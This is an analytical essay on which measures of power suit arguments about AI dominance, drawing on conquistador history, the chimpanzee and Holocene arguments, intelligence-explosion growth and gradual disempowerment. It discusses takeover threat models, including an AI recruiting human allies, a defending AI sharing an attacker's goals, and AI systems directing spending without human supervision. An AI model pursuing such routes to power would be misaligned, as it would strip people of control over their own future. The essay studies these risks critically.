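| Britain and China, 1839–42 | Britain, 1.5 to 1 | China, about 5 to 1 | Level in 1800; London by 1840 | Britain, about 10 to 1 | Britain |

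Scores for weapons and war-making predict the winner in all three contests, energy per person in two, and the size of the largest city in only one. Total energy does not clearly predict the winner in any of them. The success of the war-making scores is less impressive because Morris knew the results when he set them.

Historians remember these contests because the results were surprising, so judging by them makes size look less predictive than it is. In Arreguín-Toft's much larger sample, the side with more people and soldiers won most of the time. Size is generally useful for predicting who wins a war, but a large lead in weapons or military skill can overcome a disadvantage in numbers.

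### Can a small advantage be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, used the Spanish conquests to argue that a small group with modest advantages can take over a large region. He wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) in response to people who thought a group would need more power than everyone else combined. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called this way of thinking about military takeovers simplistic. He had read more history by then, but his overall view had not changed.

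His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who led Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean in the early 16th century. According to the essay, Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought larger armies. He aimed to seize the main ports and control the region's trade. Portugal was small, and Kokotajlo sees no obvious European lead in technology over India, China or the Middle East at the time.

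The essay says Afonso had completed this plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Portuguese ships carried heavy guns that most local fleets could not match, so Afonso's advantage at sea was larger than a comparison of whole economies suggests.

Kokotajlo doubts that guns were decisive in Mexico. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he guessed that steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. He gave this exact order only a 20 per cent chance of being right. The low rank for guns fits Trevor Dupuy's lethality index, in which an early handgun scores half as much as a sword.

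Some critics reply that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Kokotajlo points out that it played no part in Afonso's success. Afonso's case shows that a small force could capture ports without help from an epidemic, but not that one could overthrow an empire, as Cortés and Pizarro did. Without smallpox, Tenochtitlan would have had many more defenders and the Incas might not have been recovering from a civil war.

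Local allies are a bigger problem for the argument. One critic doubted that conquerors could quickly turn conquered people into soldiers, and Kokotajlo replied that Cortés did, and soon sent native armies against neighbouring states. He is right that a small group can multiply its strength this way. But if 98 per cent of the army was local, the winning side was a large coalition, and the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. A few hundred Spaniards would have been much less likely to win against an empire whose neighbours and subjects were content.

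Kokotajlo also chose three successes, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four people from his expedition are known to have survived. Ferdinand Magellan had steel armour and guns when he died in a skirmish in the Philippines in 1521. Estimating how often a small advantage was enough to win would require a list of all such expeditions, including the failures. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI.

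Even the successful expeditions gained control slowly after their victories, and some later lost it. An Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697. In China, the Mongol dynasty lasted only 89 years after it defeated the Song. Morris notes that rulers from partly settled peoples, such as the Manchus, had more success in governing China than fully nomadic ones. Portugal lost Hormuz in 1622 and Malacca, another port Afonso had captured, in 1641. It kept Goa, on the west coast of India, until 1961, but never controlled more than a small part of the country around it.

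## Which measure an argument about AI dominance needs

Writers commonly draw two opposite conclusions about AI from the history of human power. Some compare people with chimpanzees and conclude that machines smarter than people would dominate them. Others point out that human power grew while brains hardly changed, and conclude that intelligence alone would give a machine little power. Most writers on both sides give no measure of power. They need one, because a takeover, a very fast rise, a loss of resources and a catastrophe each depend on a different quantity.

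### The chimpanzee argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People are more intelligent than chimpanzees.
2. That difference explains why people are far more powerful.
3. AI systems will at some point be much more intelligent than people.
4. AI systems will then be far more powerful than people, whose future will depend on what the systems do.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem, because whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on what people do. His measure of power is one species' control over another's future, which has no unit.

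Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) compares humans with chimpanzees to answer an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet had argued that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring exceptional power, since people with very high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon, although even the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets. He argued that all human brains follow nearly the same design, so differences between people provide little evidence about what a very different mind could do.

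This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a much more capable mind is impossible. It is weaker support for the claim that intelligence explains the gap in power, because people differ from chimpanzees in other ways too. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) points out that people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate much more within their own groups. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people.

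The argument also needs a reason why greater intelligence would bring control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, found that four speakers gave one. They said that a vastly more intelligent being could predict and exploit people, who would then be unable to control or negotiate with it. Twelve speakers made a different argument, in which a very capable AI system pursues goals that leave no room for people. That argument depends on the system's goals as well as its intelligence.

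People and chimpanzees are only one pair of species, and a forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, finds no general pattern of smarter animals dominating the rest. For example, leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, and chimpanzees do not reshape the forest to get rid of leopards. The post suggests that people crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not. If so, AI systems could be much smarter than people without having as large an advantage in power as people have over chimpanzees, unless there is another threshold higher up, and nobody knows whether there is one.

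David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, objects that people judge success by what they happen to be good at, such as technology. He prefers to measure how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. His warning about circular reasoning is fair, but survival is a poor measure of dominance. Despite their long history, horseshoe crabs can't stop fishermen from collecting them for bait.

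### The Holocene argument

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. Human brains have changed little since the ice age.
2. Human power has grown enormously over the same period.
3. Most human power therefore comes from something else, such as shared knowledge, tools and institutions.
4. A machine with a better "brain" would not gain comparable power unless it had those things too.

The evidence on brains is less settled than this suggests, but no known change in them is nearly as large as the growth in human power. Chollet describes a gifted child born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never been taught to read. He thinks that human intelligence is now largely stored outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions, and that AI will be one more part of that system.

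Katja Grace makes a similar comparison in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from the institutions that let strangers work together. Grace concludes that a machine twice as smart as any person would not have technology twice as good, because no individual contributes more than a tiny part of a society's technology. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people for several years.

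In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that debates about AI should be about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". By this standard, modern people are already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg similarly separate an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with technology.

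Power over the environment is an awkward measure for an argument about AI dominance. The microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen changed their environment more than any human society has, without controlling anything. The measure also leaves out opposition from rivals. A company that can flatten a mountain has great power over its environment, but it may still lose a lawsuit to a nearby village.

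The table shows what each writer offers as evidence of power.

| Writer | Evidence of power | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Control over another species' future | None |
| Yudkowsky | Reshaping the environment, nuclear weapons, economic growth | World economic output, for growth only |
| *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* | Killing rivals and reshaping the environment | None |
| Chollet | What very intelligent people achieve, scientific progress | None for power |
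| Grace | What a person can obtain or build | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ability to modify the environment | None |
| Vinding | Language, technology, energy | Joules harvested per year |

Vinding argues that people went from harvesting no energy beyond their food to hundreds of exajoules a year. He calls this a zero-to-one change that no later species or machine can repeat. But foragers already got about as much energy from burning fuel as from food, so much of the change he describes was an increase from a low level, and such increases can continue. A change from zero also has no growth factor, so we can't use it to tell whether the next difference in power will be large or small.

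### Can the credit be divided?

The Holocene argument concludes that most human power comes from culture, as if power were a sum with a small part from brains and a large part from everything else. Brains and culture seem to work more like the sides of a rectangle:

power = brains × culture.

A field's area is its width times its length, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the area comes from the width. If either were zero, there would be no field. Physics similarly depends on both a human brain and a human society. No chimpanzee has learned physics from living near people who know it, and a child who grows up without other people does not invent it alone.

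The growth of a field's area can be divided between length and width, even though the area itself cannot. Suppose the field was once 10 metres by 10, and the farmer extended only its length until the area had grown a hundredfold. All of that growth came from length. If brains stayed the same through the Holocene, all the growth in power likewise came from other things. Width still matters, though, because doubling it would add 10,000 square metres to the present field, compared with 100 to the original. If power is likewise the product of brains and culture, an improvement in brains is worth more now than it was to foragers.

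The real relationship is probably less simple. A more general version is

power = brains^a × culture^b,

where *a* determines how much difference a better brain makes. If *a* is 1, doubling the quality of brains doubles power, and if *a* is 3, it multiplies power by eight. To estimate *a*, researchers would need to see brains change while culture stayed the same. The Holocene provides almost no such change. Chimpanzees differ from people in both brains and culture, so they do not isolate the effect either. Both arguments are therefore missing the same number.

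Yudkowsky recognised the problem. *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper on the subject, lists a discussion of how to "divide credit" for the gap between people and chimpanzees. If the factors multiply, credit can be divided only by counting the doublings from each factor, which requires knowing how much each one changed. Nobody has a scale that shows how many times better a human brain is than a chimpanzee's. The factors also influenced each other. For example, a richer diet helped people support larger brains, and they got much of that diet by using tools and cooking methods they learned from others.

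### Before the Holocene

The choice of starting date matters too. A comment under the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies that made them much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. This may be roughly right for the earliest people, but it cannot be right for people at the end of the ice age, who had settled every continent except Antarctica and probably caused most of the extinctions of large mammals, while chimpanzees still lived only in Africa.

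Klotz puts the human population 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand. If it was 300,000 then and 5 million at the start of the Holocene, it doubled about four times before the Holocene and has doubled 10.7 times since. More than a quarter of the doublings would then have come before the first farms.

In a 2026 book extract published by Literary Hub, the biologist Roland Ennos attributes this early dominance to physical power, which people concentrated with sticks and stones. He describes three Dorobo men in Kenya who approached fifteen lions eating a wildebeest, cut off a haunch and left with it. He also reports that, in experiments, recordings of human voices startled large African mammals almost twice as much as lions' roars did. Such evidence comes closer than energy capture to measuring relative power, because it records how other animals respond to people. But it cannot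 show when the animals learned to fear people, since people with guns have hunted their recent ancestors.

None of this shows that brains alone made people powerful. Settling the Arctic took warm clothing and reaching Australia took boats, and people learned from each other how to make both. But a history that begins with farming makes the human advantage look more recent, and more dependent on large societies, than it was.

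### What the Holocene argument still shows

A defender of the Holocene argument can accept that brains and culture multiply each other's effects. Growth in power while brains stayed much the same still shows how much everything else can vary. A forager who captured 5,000 kilocalories a day had much the same kind of brain as an American who captured 230,000, and their intelligence alone would not have shown which of them had a car. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without a society gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". The argument is therefore a strong reply to the idea that a machine would become powerful simply by reaching human-level intelligence.

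AI systems, however, start with much of what people have learned since the Stone Age, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. Grace herself guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. They may lack knowledge that people pick up only by working together, such as how to run a particular factory. Their power also depends on what society allows them to do. A person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, money and legal rights, and the owners of an AI system can keep its earnings.

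Population growth supplied about three-quarters of the doublings in total energy capture since the ice age, while human brains did not change. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years; once a company has trained an AI system, it can run more copies for the cost of the computers and electricity. People usually cite the Holocene argument as a reason to expect AI to gain power slowly, but if power depends heavily on how many minds work together, it may also be a reason to expect AI to gain power quickly.

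How much the copies would achieve depends on how well they cooperate. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently because speech is slow, and he expects machines to do better. The game supports only his point about people. It doesn't show whether a thousand copies of an AI system would work together like good colleagues or repeat one another's mistakes.

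### Matching measures to conclusions

"Dominance" can refer to several outcomes, each of which requires different evidence. AI systems might defeat people in a conflict, improve faster than governments can respond, gradually acquire most of the world's resources, or cause enormous damage without controlling anything.

| Conclusion about AI | What its supporters need to measure | Closest historical evidence |
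|---|---|---|
| It could take over | Power relative to people, including people who use AI | Contests between unequal sides |
| It could rise very fast | Growth rates and how long each improvement takes | Growth of population and world product |
| It could displace people | Shares of income, land, energy and decisions | Shares of plant growth and biomass |
| It could cause a catastrophe | Destructive capacity | Weapon yields and lethality |

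A takeover depends on relative power. The 16,000-fold growth in total energy capture compares people with their ancestors rather than with a rival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of two countries that can each destroy the other. Both have reason to negotiate until one finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. The weaker country then loses most of its bargaining power, even though it may be as well armed as before.

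Chess shows how a modest lead on an absolute scale can become a decisive relative one. Vinding gives ratings of about 300 for a beginner and 2,882 for the best human player ever, along with an estimate of 3,600 for the best possible machine. He uses these numbers to show that the human range is wide, since the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But the standard rating formula gives that human an expected score of only

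1 ÷ (1 + 10^(718 ÷ 400)) ≈ 1.6 per cent

against the machine. A player this far behind almost always loses, however small the gap looks beside the human range. Real conflicts differ from chess because the sides do not start with equal pieces. The best player in the world could still lose after starting without a queen and both rooks, and an AI system with no money, factories or allies would start much further behind than that.

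An AI attempting a takeover would face people who also have AI tools. Grace notes that an AI agent might make art much faster than a person could in 2015, but hardly faster than a person with the art software of late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is a good objection to comparing a future machine with an unaided person, but it assumes that the tools stay on the human side. If the system that people rely on for defence shares the attacker's goals, adding its abilities to the human total overstates human power.

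The more intelligent side does not win every conflict either. A comment on the forum post describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can beat a cleverer opponent, who now has to swerve or crash. Allies can matter too. The Spaniards conquered Mexico with a mostly local army, and an AI system might likewise need less power of its own if it could recruit people, though it would then depend on allies with their own aims.

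### How fast a rise could be

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about past growth partly because they use different measures. Chollet writes that scientific progress has been linear and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but says that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. Both can be right about what they measure, because output can double repeatedly while major discoveries arrive at a steady pace.

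By De Long's estimates, world product doubled about once every 550 years between 1 CE and 1800, and about once every 25 years over the next two centuries. Without his correction for new goods, the later doubling time is about 34 years. Growth became about 16 to 22 times faster while human brains stayed roughly the same. This is strong evidence against assuming that past growth rates will continue, but it does not show what the next rate will be.

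*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses the same history to argue for the opposite of Chollet's conclusion. Yudkowsky expects an AI system to grow faster than human societies have because it could use its gains to add processors or improve its software, whereas people could not use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. This follows only if better "brains" bring large returns, and Holocene history cannot be used to measure those returns.

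He compares the process to a nuclear reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Let *k* be the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to on average. In a simple version for AI, each round of improvement makes the next one *k* times as large, and the total after many rounds is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first is about 117 times as large as the first. Yudkowsky calls a *k* below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". With a *k* slightly above 1, growth would resemble that of the present world economy, but would speed up as AI took on more of the work. A *k* well above 1 would produce an explosion.

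The time between rounds matters as much as *k*. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a few neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same *k* and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that had to wait for new chip factories would improve far more slowly than one that only had to rewrite its own software.

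Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is that human evolution did not slow down as brains improved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified. The evidence is also about how natural selection improved brains, and engineers working on software may face quite different obstacles. Growth rates since the ice age are more relevant to economic speed, but they come from a time when no one could redesign the workers.

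### Losing resources without losing a war

People could lose most of their influence without any conflict. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. US workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output. If AI systems did most of the work, people could lose their wages and their influence over what companies make. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to voters.

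Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share that people direct falls from 100 to 20 per cent. People are relatively disempowered, even though they now direct 200 units and are twice as rich. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if they can no longer afford basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Energy capture per person or average income would show the absolute decline but not the relative one that came before it.

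An argument about AI dominance should therefore use shares. The human share of plant growth and the weight of people and livestock relative to wild mammals both show how one group can crowd out others without trying to. But the comparison works better for land than for money, because plant growth has a fixed limit in a way that economic output does not.

Wages are an imperfect measure of AI systems' share of economic power. If workers' income falls and the owners of AI companies receive the difference, all the money still goes to people, though to fewer of them. AI systems would gain economic power only if they decided how the money was spent. An argument about AI dominance therefore needs to measure the share of spending, hiring and investment that AI systems control without effective human supervision, which ordinary income statistics do not record.

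Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards giving AI systems more control, because companies that supervise them closely will be slower. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to work the other way, because poorly controlled systems will make too many costly mistakes. Grace adds that employers have reason to avoid systems they can't trust, even when their work is equally good. The outcome depends on whether the savings from less supervision exceed the cost of the errors, which will differ between industries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress.

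### Catastrophe without control

Causing a catastrophe requires much less power than taking over. A group that could never govern a country might still be able to poison its water or start a war that destroys it. The relevant measure is how much damage an AI system, or someone using one, could do before being stopped. Economic output, energy use and city size are poor measures of this, because destroying something usually takes far less effort than building or running it.

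Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens to wipe out the species that has it, and that even an AI system with good aims would inherit this danger. His examples of long-lived species, such as horseshoe crabs, support only the narrower point that a species unable to build nuclear weapons cannot destroy itself with them. The age of a species provides no evidence about whether people or AI systems will destroy themselves this way, because that depends on their decisions and safeguards.

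The Holocene argument is less reassuring here than it is about takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified systems and different pressures, so their claim that people can limit the power of AI may hold for hospitals and banks but not for weapons. Grace's doubts that a lone machine could outdo the Manhattan Project are more relevant because they concern inventing new weapons, but they apply less to a system that uses weapons or software people have already built.

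### AI's share of the world's energy

Energy capture is the best-documented long-run measure of human power, so it is natural to apply it to AI. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average of

485 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 gigawatts,

or just under 0.3 per cent of the 19.3 terawatts that the world used in 2019. Power stations that burn coal or gas may use two or three times as much energy as they deliver, but even if all data centres relied on them, the share would stay below 1 per cent. World energy use has also grown since 2019, and many data centres mainly store files or stream video, so the share for AI alone is smaller still.

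The same industry looks enormous next to human energy use at the start of the Holocene. Epoch AI, a research institute, ranks Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), at about 946 megawatts. That would have met the energy needs of 3.9 million foragers. All of humanity captured about 1,200 megawatts in 10,000 BCE, and the gap between the two power figures is much smaller than the uncertainty in how many foragers were alive then.

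The 0.3 per cent figure does not show that AI is weak. A resting body uses roughly 80 watts and the brain takes about a fifth of that, so 8.2 billion human brains use some 130 gigawatts. This is about 0.7 per cent of the world's energy, yet people use those brains to decide what happens to most of the rest. Someone can control a power station without consuming its electricity. The foragers who hunted mammoths also captured very little energy by modern standards.

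The comparison with foragers does not show that one data centre is as powerful as early humanity. Foragers used their energy to hunt, travel and raise children, while a data centre turns electricity into calculations and heat. It also depends on people for maintenance and power, and its owners can switch it off.

The share is a better measure of displacement, because people cannot use the same electricity for something else. Data centres' consumption would have to double about seven and a half times to reach half of the 2019 total. This would take 30 years if it doubled every four years, a rate chosen only for illustration. Local competition could become serious much earlier, because a very large data centre draws its power from one region's grid. Even then, higher electricity bills would not show whether AI systems or their human owners had gained power.

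Tests of AI systems can measure abilities that energy statistics cannot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the cyber abilities of advanced models, including whether they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A new model may do much better on such a test than an older one without using more electricity.

Tests of this kind are more relevant to takeover and catastrophe than how much electricity a model uses. But success against a practice target does not show that a model could defeat people defending a real network. To measure relative power, testers would need to set models against well-prepared defenders who had AI systems of their own, and see who kept control of the network.
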